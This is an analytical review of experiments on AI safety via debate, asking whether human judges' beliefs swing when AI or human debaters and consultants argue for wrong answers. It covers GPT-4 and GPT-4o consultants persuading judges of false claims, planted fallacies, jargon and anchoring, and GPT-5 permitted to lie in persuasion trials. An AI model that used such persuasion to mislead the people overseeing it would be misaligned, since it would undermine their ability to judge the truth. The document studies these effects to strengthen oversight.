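In the early 1990s, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. The adjustment includes a contrast effect, in which stronger beliefs fall more after negative evidence and rise less after positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, a study of financial judgments.

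Suppose that each positive item of evidence closes half the gap between the current belief and 1, and each negative item halves the belief. If the belief starts at 0.5, a positive item followed by a negative one takes it to 0.75 and then 0.375. In the opposite order, it goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. The evidence is the same, but the last item has more influence on the final belief. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and when the first item has more influence they call it a primacy effect. If positive and negative items kept alternating, the belief would end up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 indefinitely.

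Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that in short, simple tasks people would show recency if they reported their belief after every item and primacy if they reported it only at the end. They expected recency in complex tasks either way, because people with too much to hold in mind would adjust their beliefs step by step even if nobody asked them to.

Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with 159 mock jurors and a case loosely based on a real murder trial. Each juror read four items of evidence from one side, prosecution or defence, and then four from the other. Some jurors estimated the probability of guilt after every item, and the others only after each side's full set.

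| When jurors gave estimates | Effect of order on the final estimate |
|---|---|
| After every item | 0.67 if the prosecution came last, 0.48 if the defence did |
| After each full set | No significant difference |

Among the jurors who answered after every item, the order also affected the verdicts. In a second experiment, 93 jurors judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a whole, and the order no longer made a significant difference.

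The jurors also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate how much each juror's belief should have changed. When jurors answered after every item, their beliefs stayed close to the calculated values. A series of changes that each look reasonable can therefore lead to a result that depends on who spoke last.

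Auditors show a similar but less consistent pattern. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel found in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* that the order of evidence didn't affect auditors' beliefs when it all pointed the same way. When the evidence was mixed, order mattered in one experiment only if auditors answered step by step, but in another it mattered whether or not they did. Debaters who argue for opposite answers give the judge mixed evidence.

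Training may not prevent order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects even after training meant to help people understand the task. The effects were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the claims of two opposing debaters tend to be. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people practised using two clues to identify planes as hostile or commercial, with feedback each time. The order of the clues still influenced their beliefs.

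Michael and colleagues asked debate judges for a credence at every turn, and the repeated questions may have caused some of the recency effect in the judges' trajectories. An overseer could check for this by asking some judges for a credence only at the end and comparing their final credences with those of judges who reported at every turn. But the overseer couldn't measure swings for judges who reported only once.

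### Evidence that people don't see

The economist Benjamin Enke tested whether people allow for missing evidence in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants estimated an average from a set of numbers, but after a first guess they saw only the numbers that fell on the same side as that guess. They could have worked out what kind of numbers were missing.

For example, suppose the numbers lie between 50 and 150. Someone who guessed high sees 120, 130 and 140, and knows that three other numbers are missing because they were below 100. The visible numbers average 130, but the average of all six is probably close to 100. A substantial fraction of Enke's participants just averaged the numbers they saw. Further experiments suggested that many never thought about the missing numbers, and that the mistake was more common when the calculation was harder.

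Participants in Enke's experiment took selected evidence at face value, like the politician who received four genuine examples about the minimum wage from each economist. If debate judges do the same, their credences will move toward each speaker's side in turn. In the experiment, a fixed rule determined which numbers were hidden, and nobody was trying to win. A debater chooses what to leave out, and a judge who hasn't read the story is less likely than Enke's participants to work out what is missing.

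## How do human judges' beliefs move during debates?

To test whether judges' beliefs swing when debaters manipulate them, researchers need credences from several points in each debate. But researchers mostly want to know whether judges reach the right answer, which requires far fewer measurements. Of three experiments with human judges, only the one by Michael and colleagues recorded credences every round. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) asked judges for their beliefs before and after the debate.

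| Experiment | Debates with human judges | When judges reported beliefs | What the data can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 241, about stories the judges hadn't read | Before the debate and after every round | Excess movement and swings between rounds, but not speaker-following |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448, about COVID-19 claims | Before and after | Whether changes in belief made judges more accurate, but not swings |
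| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 92, about little-known science | Before and after | Whether changes of answer favoured the truth, but not swings |
| Carro and colleagues, group discussions | 232 judges, on the same topics | Before the debate, after it, and after a discussion | The same, and whether discussion changed answers again |

None of these researchers labelled individual speeches as honest or manipulative, so no row of the table allows a complete test of the conjecture.

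### Credences every round

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, who took turns as judges and experts. The experts were human in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 87 debates and 76 consultancies. With human experts, judges were more accurate in debates (84%) than in consultancies (74%), and debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. With GPT-4, accuracy was about the same in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%).

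The researchers also measured how much judges learned, using the rise in the base-2 logarithm of the credence in the right answer. A judge whose credence in it rises from 0.5 to 1 gains one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies, or roughly 0.24 and 0.04 bits over an average session.

These gains are small for judges who were right so often. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 0.84 would gain 0.37 bits, and one who was right 74% of the time and reported 0.74 would gain 0.17. Overconfidence can explain the shortfall. A judge who ends with a credence of 0.99 in the wrong answer loses 5.6 bits, which cancels the gains from almost six equally confident right answers.

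In every format, judges who were more than 90% confident were overconfident. In human debates, those who finished at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. If they reached that confidence in a single step from 50%, the excess-movement test would miss the error.

Judges in human debates were underconfident when their credence was below 90%. If answers that a judge calls 70% likely are right more than 70% of the time, further evidence will tend to push the credence up, in the direction it has already moved, which produces too little movement. So the judges' calibration gives no reason to expect large excess movement in these debates, though it can't rule it out.

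The design also hides any tendency for judges to move toward whoever is speaking. Debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and took turns after that, but the judge saw each round's speeches only once both debaters had submitted them. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and the researchers didn't want the delay to give them away. Because judges reported each credence after a pair of speeches, the credences don't show swings within a round.

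### Why individual judges swung

Michael and colleagues printed some sessions in full, with the judge's comments and credences. One debate was about a story called *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued, correctly, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge's credence in A went

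0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.99.

The movement is 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.39² = 0.28, and uncertainty fell by 0.24, which leaves an excess of 0.04.

The judge's comments explain the swing. After the first round, the judge leaned toward B because they thought A's evidence didn't mention arms, but A had quoted a line about the police finding "a cache of small arms". When A pointed this out, the judge apologised ("not sure where I was mentally last week") and moved toward A. The last rise came when the judge noticed that A's quotations, which showed Pashkov framing the Cubans, came from later in the story than B's. The judge's careless reading caused the first move, and correcting it helped cause the reversal.

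The next table adds three other sessions that the researchers chose to illustrate particular points.

| Session | Credence in answer A | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cool War*, debate | 0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.24 | Right |
| *The Cool War*, consultancy | 0.50 five times, then 0.30, 0.50, 0.50, 0.54, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Wrong |
| *Muck Man*, consultancy | 0.45, 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.75, 0.65, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | Right |
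| *Stalemate in Space*, debate | 0.50, 0.65, 0.25, 0.67, 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.24 | Wrong |

In the *Cool War* consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer over eleven speeches. The judge kept asking for more quotations and suspected that the consultant was hiding something. The consultant barely moved the belief of the judge, who still voted for the consultant's answer with a credence of only 0.60.

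The *Muck Man* judge changed direction five times. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person altered to live on another planet, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, superhuman powers. The judge's credence rose and fell as the consultant released fragments of the text. Eventually the judge's questions brought out a passage saying that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, and the judge settled on the right answer. The swings came from a judge successfully questioning a dishonest expert. They were also too small to be very surprising. By Davis's formula, an ideal judge could make six changes of at least 0.1, in alternating directions, up to 30% of the time.

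The debate about *Stalemate in Space* looks most like the conjecture's picture of a manipulated judge. The judge's beliefs swung widely, moved nearly twice as much as the judge's uncertainty fell, and ended confidently on the wrong answer. But the honest debater, the one arguing for the right answer, had deliberately misreported the story. The opponent challenged the claim, and the judge sided with the opponent.

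Sessions picked for their interest are poor evidence of how often judges swing, but Michael and colleagues also printed five human debates chosen at random. In these, movement averaged 0.16 and uncertainty fell by an average of 0.22. In four, the judge moved only toward the right answer. In the fifth, about a story called *Jupiter's Joke*, the judge's credence in the wrong answer rose from 0.50 to 0.65, fell back to 0.50, and then rose to 0.90. The honest debater had misread part of the story, the opponent caught the mistake, and the judge treated it as "a flat-out lie".

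In both of the printed debates in which the judge's beliefs swung and the verdict was wrong, the losing debater had said something false and the winner had exposed it. An overseer who blamed the swings on the winner's rhetoric would have been mistaken.

Five debates are far too few to estimate average excess movement. But if they are typical, total movement across the 154 human debates is about 25, well above the minimum of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for their test. The data are public, so researchers can run the test on all 154.

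### What went wrong in the mistaken debates

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict with human experts, often giving one verdict several tags. The percentages they report fit a total of 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies, which gives the following counts for debates:

| Tagged cause | Mistaken debates, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The honest debater didn't use important evidence | 11 |
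| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 |
| The dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 7 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 |
| The judge fell for rhetoric and style | 2 |
| The honest debater said something false and was exposed | 2 |
| The judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 2 |

The researchers call the last of these a "last-minute swing" and suggest an extra round as a remedy. It is the only tag that describes how a judge's beliefs moved, and it applies to two debates and one consultancy. The researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, so the count can't be compared with one for correct verdicts. If judges stopped right after changing sides just as often when they were right, these swings would not help predict a wrong verdict.

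The most common problems would probably not cause swings. A judge who overlooks a good argument moves too little, and so does one who never hears the best evidence. Rhetoric and style account for as few cases as last-minute swings do. That may understate manipulation, since playing to a judge's false intuition could also count. But a debater who does this pushes the judge toward something they already find plausible, so the judge's credence may rise steadily.

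### Debates about claims people already have opinions on

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about stories from the same collection that Michael and colleagues later used. The judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so they depended less on the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated, and human judges who couldn't see the story reached up to 88% accuracy. Selecting for more persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, so a debater's ability to sway a judge is not in itself a bad sign.

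In those experiments, judges began with almost no opinion. Rahman and colleagues instead used disputed claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant. Judges said whether each claim was true and how confident they were, questioned the AI systems over three rounds, and then answered again.

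| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

In the debates, squared error fell by 0.041. For ideal judges, average movement between the two reports would equal that fall. Movement would be about that large if a quarter of judges changed their credence by 0.4 and the rest didn't change theirs. About 26% of the judges changed their answer, and others became more or less confident in the one they had, so actual movement was probably larger than 0.041. That would mean the judges moved more than the evidence warranted.

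Consultancy requires no such guess. The consultants made judges' beliefs less accurate, raising squared error by 0.069, whereas an ideal judge's expected error never rises. The rise counts as a fall of −0.069, and movement can't be negative, so movement exceeded the fall in error by at least 0.069.

Both starting errors are above 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, so the judges were overconfident before they heard any arguments. Even after a debate, their error was only slightly below 0.25. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21.

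The comparison between the formats isn't entirely fair, because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first and then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may come from having better judges, although the starting errors were nearly equal.

### Following a consultant

Consultancy has only one speaker, so researchers can see whether judges follow that speaker even if the judges don't report a credence after every speech. Rahman and colleagues broke down their results by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge agreed with the consultant at the start. Readers can use those figures to calculate how many judges shared the consultant's view before and after.

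| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges who agreed before | Judges who agreed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 points |
| Wrong | 230 | 39.1% | 62.6% | +23.5 points |

Consultants won over as many judges when they were wrong as when they were right. The judges seem to have responded to someone arguing with them, largely regardless of whether the arguments were good.

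The martingale property applies to credences, not verdicts, so an ideal judge could side with the consultant more often than before if the judge was hesitant in those cases and very sure in the rest that the consultant was wrong. That probably doesn't explain these judges' verdicts, because their squared error rose and many were overconfident.

The judges who worked with Michael and colleagues were much better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones. Dishonest human consultants persuaded them 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, as the design intended, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. The difference may be because these judges could demand verified quotations for as many rounds as they liked, while the COVID-19 consultants had three rounds and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

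The COVID-19 consultants did not need much emotional rhetoric either. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in each session. Stories, rapport and appeals to empathy were rare. Consultants and debaters alike most often presented conflicting evidence, and a misleading argument of this kind looks much like an honest one to a judge.

### Do changes of mind favour the truth?

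If judges changed their minds mostly because someone had misled them, those who changed their answer should usually end up wrong. Carro and colleagues designed their experiment so that judges could switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about scientific developments that few people know much about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. They balanced the sample so that about half of the judges had the right general idea about the topic (here, that supersonic aircraft exist). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then debated for three rounds.

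The experiments involved 507 people, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The size of the first improvement is partly luck. The judges started below 50%, so they would have improved even by tossing a coin for their second answer. Coin tosses would give 92 people a score of 57.6% or better about 9% of the time. But another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a second answer before discussing it with others. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This improvement is smaller than the first, but coin tosses would almost never produce a final score that high.

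Among the 92 lone judges, 4% changed from a right answer to a wrong one and 21% from wrong to right. Among judges with a consultant, 22.5% changed from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. The table below shows right-to-wrong changes as a share of judges who started right, and wrong-to-right changes as a share of those who started wrong, so that a group doesn't look better just because more of its judges started wrong. It covers all 324 debate judges from this experiment and includes the equivalent figures from Rahman and colleagues.

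| Experiment and format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy of judges who changed their answer | Accuracy of judges who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% | 63% | 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% | 48% | 67% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 16% | 35% | 70% | 55% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% | 47% | 50% |

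In both experiments, judges corrected wrong answers no more often in debates than in consultancies. But fewer judges abandoned right answers in debates, presumably because a debater was there to defend those answers. Most changes of answer in debates were therefore improvements, while those in consultancies were about as likely to be mistakes as improvements.

The last two columns show how a crude version of the warning sign would perform, in which an overseer distrusts any judge who changed their answer. It would have helped somewhat in the COVID-19 debates, where judges who changed were right less often than those who didn't. It would have backfired in the science debates, where judges who changed were right more often. The difference probably comes from what the judges knew at the start. The COVID-19 judges were right 63% of the time before the debate, so by changing their answer they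 risked giving up a correct one. The science judges were only guessing, so they risked little by changing. A judge who hasn't read the story in a reading-comprehension debate is in the same position as the science judges.

Because these experiments collected only two reports from each judge, they can show that a single change of mind is often a good sign, but not whether repeated changes, or swings, are.

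Judges' confidence was a poor indicator of what they had learned. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rose from 58 to 68 among the 92 lone debate judges, and from 57 to 73 among those who talked to a consultant, who became no more accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the rise among judges who heard no opponent may be overconfidence. It also fits the pattern in which a credulous judge who hears only one persuader becomes certain too quickly and shows too little movement in their beliefs.

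Within debates, confidence was more useful. Carro and colleagues combined judges from several of their debate conditions. Keeping only those who were at least 85% confident afterwards raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left only 28% of the verdicts. Overseers can measure final confidence with a single question, so tracking beliefs throughout the debate would be worthwhile only if it improved on that measure.

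For comparison, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator and no assigned sides to defend. Seven changed from a right answer to a wrong one and six from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at about 62%. Some judges will change their minds after an ordinary conversation with other judges, without improving their overall accuracy.

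## What happens when words without evidence are added?

Experimenters can find out which words move a judge by adding words to a debate and comparing the result with a version that lacks them, since watching a debate can't show this for certain.

### Irrelevant clues in a theft investigation

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind, because the researchers knew how an ideal judge would respond to every message. They recruited 379 people at the University of Siena. Some read about a series of thefts with two suspects, then received ten more clues and reported after each one how likely each suspect was to be guilty.

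A computer picked the clues at random. Each round had a 45% chance of a clue against the real thief, a 30% chance of a clue against the other suspect, and a 25% chance of a clue that mentioned neither, such as the mayor offering a reward. Participants knew these percentages. A clue against a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise an ideal judge's probability that the suspect is guilty from 0.5 to 0.6. A clue that mentions neither suspect should leave that probability unchanged. Every report earned money under a proper scoring rule, so participants had a reason to be honest throughout.

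Two other groups faced the same problem in different forms. One saw coloured balls drawn from an urn, with white balls as the irrelevant draws. The other read the theft story, but with a message that there was no new clue in place of each irrelevant clue.

| What participants saw in the uninformative rounds | Participants | Average change in belief | Share who reset toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
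| An irrelevant clue | 128 | 0.142 | 45% |
| A white ball | 139 | 0.103 | 31% |
| A message that there was no new clue | 112 | 0.051 | 11% |

The ideal change is zero in every row. Some of the measured change probably comes from imprecise reporting, since people changed their answers slightly even after a message with no clue in it. But on average, irrelevant clues moved beliefs more than a real clue should move an ideal judge who starts at 0.5.

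Whichever suspect a participant favoured, an irrelevant clue tended to pull their belief back toward 0.5, and the pull was stronger the further the belief was from 0.5. The last column gives the number of participants whose reports best fit a rule of responding in the right direction to real clues but returning to 0.5 after an irrelevant one. Participants could see all the earlier clues in every round, so they hadn't forgotten the evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues leave the cause open. People may be trying to fit every detail into the story, or wondering why someone mentioned it.

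### How irrelevant details produce swings

A return to 0.5 counts twice toward excess movement, because the belief moves and the judge becomes less certain. If a judge's belief falls from 0.8 to 0.5, movement is 0.09 and uncertainty rises by 0.09, so excess movement is 0.18.

Suppose a judge hears two real clues against the same suspect, each followed by an irrelevant one. An ideal judge's credence in that suspect's guilt goes

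0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.69, 0.69.

A judge who resets completely goes

0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50.

All the evidence points the same way, yet the second judge's belief reverses three times and ends where it began.

Albertazzi and colleagues used the reset rates from their experiment to simulate how much this would delay a decision. People who had to be 90% sure before deciding needed a median of 41 signals with irrelevant clues and 29 with no-clue messages. At 95%, they needed 78 and 45. Both groups stopped at about the same level of certainty, so the slower group's beliefs moved more for the same reduction in uncertainty.

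This is the best causal evidence that words without evidence can make beliefs swing, but it supports only part of the conjecture. The irrelevant clues favoured neither suspect, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. White balls, which contain no words, had a weaker version of the same effect.

A debater could use the effect on purpose. Irrelevant detail would help a debater who is behind and hurt one who is ahead. But an ideal judge would take the detail as a sign that the debater had nothing better to quote, and would consider that debater's answer less likely to be right.

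### Rhetoric planted in AI debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) added rhetoric to one side of a debate. Language models argued over who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

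For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones. In an altered debate, one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring.** The speaker picks one early point and keeps returning to it as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Fallacies.** The speaker relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
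- **Jargon.** The speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity.** The speaker gives a longer argument with an additional reason.

In half of the altered debates, the side accusing the culprit used the technique, and in the rest, the other side did. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a side.

| Who used the technique | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
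|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 71% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 67% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 50% |

Across the altered debates, judges chose the side with the planted technique 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift toward that side at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate is half the gap between the last two rows of the table and assumes the techniques are equally useful to both speakers. Only the second speaker gained compared with the ordinary debates, but 72 judges are too few to rule out a modest gain for the first speaker.

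The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity is a poor example of words without evidence, because the longer speeches included additional facts from the story. An ideal judge might also have moved toward the side that gave them.

Two features of the design probably made the techniques look more effective than they would be in a real debate. First, the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the planted side and moved none away. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, and the case for debate depends on such replies. On the other hand, the researchers told the models which techniques to use, and models trained to win might find more effective ones.

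The judges learned very little from any of these debates. They were right about 52% of the time overall, and they did no better in the ordinary debates than in the altered ones. Confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones. If the judges' beliefs started near 0.5, any large change would therefore have exceeded the improvement in their accuracy, whether or not anyone had planted a technique.

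In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 7 only after reading all six speeches. The experiment shows that planted rhetoric can change verdicts, but with no ratings from during the debates, it can't show whether judges' beliefs swung before the verdict.

Asking judges about manipulation didn't work well either. After the verdict, 55% of judges in the altered debates reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% in the ordinary ones. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a technique. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), perhaps because noticing the technique protected them. But they were asked after the verdict, so they may also have been more willing to call a side biased once they had rejected it.

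### Who speaks first

In the same experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, where judges were right 75% and 32% of the time, respectively.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a first-speaker advantage, but that is hard to establish because the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. The first pair doesn't seem to have been easier, since the six AI judges found the culprit in 5 of 12 attempts on the ordinary debates from that pair and in 8 of 12 on the others. Still, four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking first from the strength of each side's case.

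By contrast, Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that debates in which one side replies to the other within a round favour the second speaker. They therefore had their debaters write at the same time. They also produced a copy of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask judges for their beliefs. Liu and colleagues asked only at the end, which Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts will favour the first speaker in short, simple tasks. A judge's beliefs will move too little if the judge sticks with the first speaker, and will swing if the judge follows the latest one.

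Swapping the speaking order cancels a position effect in average accuracy, but doesn't remove it from any one judge's trajectory. If every judge moves toward the last speaker, half will move toward A and half toward B. The verdicts then show no overall bias, even though each judge's belief moved for a bad reason.

### A steady push

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did ask for probabilities at several points, although their main experiment had one AI adviser and no opponent. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions each, about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Participants gave a probability on their own, another after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

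Reading the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, and doing research made them more confident still. This happened even when the answer was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent it.

An ideal judge's credence in a wrong answer should fall on average as evidence comes in. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if it didn't settle the question. Web searches may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Participants ended up 73% to 74% accurate, about the same as if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

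A steady rise like this contains no swings, so an overseer looking for swings would miss it. The same is true when a credulous judge hears only a consultant.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a smaller push of this kind.

In this 2026 experiment, people made a difficult decision alone, then again after seeing an AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate.

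People seem to be swayed less by one side when they have also heard the other. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot about similar problems, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The conversation multiplied the typical odds on the chatbot's preferred answer by about 5 among people who hadn't read the arguments, and by about 3 among those who had. Those who had read them were also more accurate when the chatbot's preferred answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall.

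### Why planted rhetoric might leave no swings

The techniques that Liu and colleagues planted could have changed verdicts in the same steady way. If jargon moved a judge from 0.50 to 0.59 in one step, there would be no excess movement. (The 8.6-point shift in verdicts doesn't reveal the size of the shift in beliefs. A few judges may have changed their minds completely, or many may have moved slightly across the midpoint.)

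Anchoring could even manipulate a judge by preventing a change of mind, so that the judge's belief moves less than it would in an honest debate. Suppose the belief is at 0.7 after A's argument, and B's reply contains evidence that should bring it back to 0.5. If A has persuaded the judge to measure everything against one early point, the belief may stay at 0.7.

Liu and colleagues also never planted techniques on both sides of the same debate, which is where the conjecture predicts the largest swings.

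### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would combine the known evidence of the theft study with the opposing speakers of the debate study. Researchers would write versions of each debate that share the same facts but in which neither, one or both sides use manipulative rhetoric. They would randomly assign judges to these versions and ask for a credence after every speech. Each story would appear in both speaking orders, and in some versions the opponent could respond to the rhetoric.

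The conjecture predicts more excess movement in the manipulated versions than in the honest ones. If excess movement has a standard deviation of 0.2 across judges, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two versions with 80% power would take about 250 judges per version.

Some speeches should contain no evidence, to help identify why the judge's beliefs move. Suppose the judge favours A, and one side gives such a speech when the judge expected evidence.

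| Who gives the empty speech | Ideal judge's credence in A | Credence of a judge who resets | Credence of a judge who follows the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's debater | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| B's debater | Rises | Falls | Falls |

The two rows together distinguish the three kinds of judge, but neither does so alone. A judge who resets would show excess movement without being persuaded by either side.

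Another group of judges should give a credence only at the end, to check whether asking repeatedly changes the verdict. Liu and colleagues have released all 68 of their debates, so a first version of the experiment could reuse them and ask for a credence after each speech.

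## What do turn-by-turn persuasion experiments show?

Most persuasion researchers measure a belief only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked for the belief after every message, using a web platform called PersuasionTrace.

Participants first rated how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. In the standard version it sent four messages of at most 300 characters each, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Participants rated their agreement again after each message.

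The trajectories come from 84 people who all discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid." Almost two-thirds started at 65 or higher, so GPT-5 was usually defending social media. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the trajectories into two groups. The table gives shifts on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | People | Average shift toward GPT-5's side | Typical path |
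|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shift | 44 | 0.039 | Stays near the starting point |
| Larger shift | 40 | 0.437 | Moves a long way early, then drifts partly back and settles |

Neither typical path goes back and forth, although averages can hide individual swings. The only reversal is the second group's partial drift back, in a setting where a single persuader always pushes the same way.

### Does the drift back violate the martingale property?

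If someone's agreement with the statement falls from 0.80 to 0.30 after GPT-5's first message, and they can expect it to rise to 0.40 by the end, an ideal reasoner in their place would have gone straight to 0.40. So if people predictably drift back after a large early jump, they are violating the martingale property.

The clusters can't establish this, because the algorithm grouped people by their whole trajectories, including the later ratings. Suppose one message raises the beliefs of 100 ideal reasoners to 0.80, and the next moves half of them to 0.70 and half to 0.90. The average is still 0.80, but if an algorithm puts the fifty who fell in their own group, that group will have risen early and then fallen partway back.

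Sorting can also hide a drift back. If the algorithm had sorted the same 100 people only by how far they ended from where they began, the larger-shift group would have been the fifty who kept moving in the same direction and ended at 0.90. Moore and colleagues say that their clusters depended largely on overall movement, so the clustering may have hidden some of the drift back instead of creating it. A better test would select everyone who moved a long way after the first message, average their later movement, and correct for reporting errors.

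Averaging over all 84 people avoids the sorting problem. Their beliefs moved about 0.23 toward GPT-5's side on average. GPT-5's side depended only on each person's starting rating, so ideal reasoners with correct expectations about GPT-5 would have moved by zero on average.

Some of the 0.23 may not come from persuasion. GPT-5 always argued against the starting rating, so anyone who had overstated their view at first would seem to move toward GPT-5 when they corrected it. But in three other groups, totalling 162 people, beliefs moved significantly more than in a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The control group had nine people, so it gives only a rough idea of how much ratings move without persuasion.

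### Emotion, authority and logic

Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: to logic, emotion, and the speaker's own authority. They ran the same analysis on 750 debates from an earlier experiment.

| Conversations | Logic | Emotion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 about various statements | No clear link | No clear link | Smaller shifts |
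| 750 from the earlier experiment | No clear link | No clear link | Smaller shifts |
| 84 about social media | No clear link | More common in the larger-shift group | No clear link |

The significant results all have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence for this many comparisons. They are also only correlations. A persuader may start citing credentials after seeing that someone isn't changing their mind, in which case appeals to authority would be correlated with small shifts in belief even if they helped a little.

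Of this study's findings, the link between emotion and the larger-shift group comes closest to supporting the conjecture. People in that group moved early and then partly returned, as they would if emotional appeals wore off. But the two groups differ mainly in how far people moved, so emotion may go with larger shifts whether or not they partly reverse.

We also can't tell whether the emotional appeals misled people, because most of the statements were matters of opinion, with no correct answer to compare the final ratings against. One of the messages counted as emotional mentions children being bullied, which is relevant to whether social media do harm.

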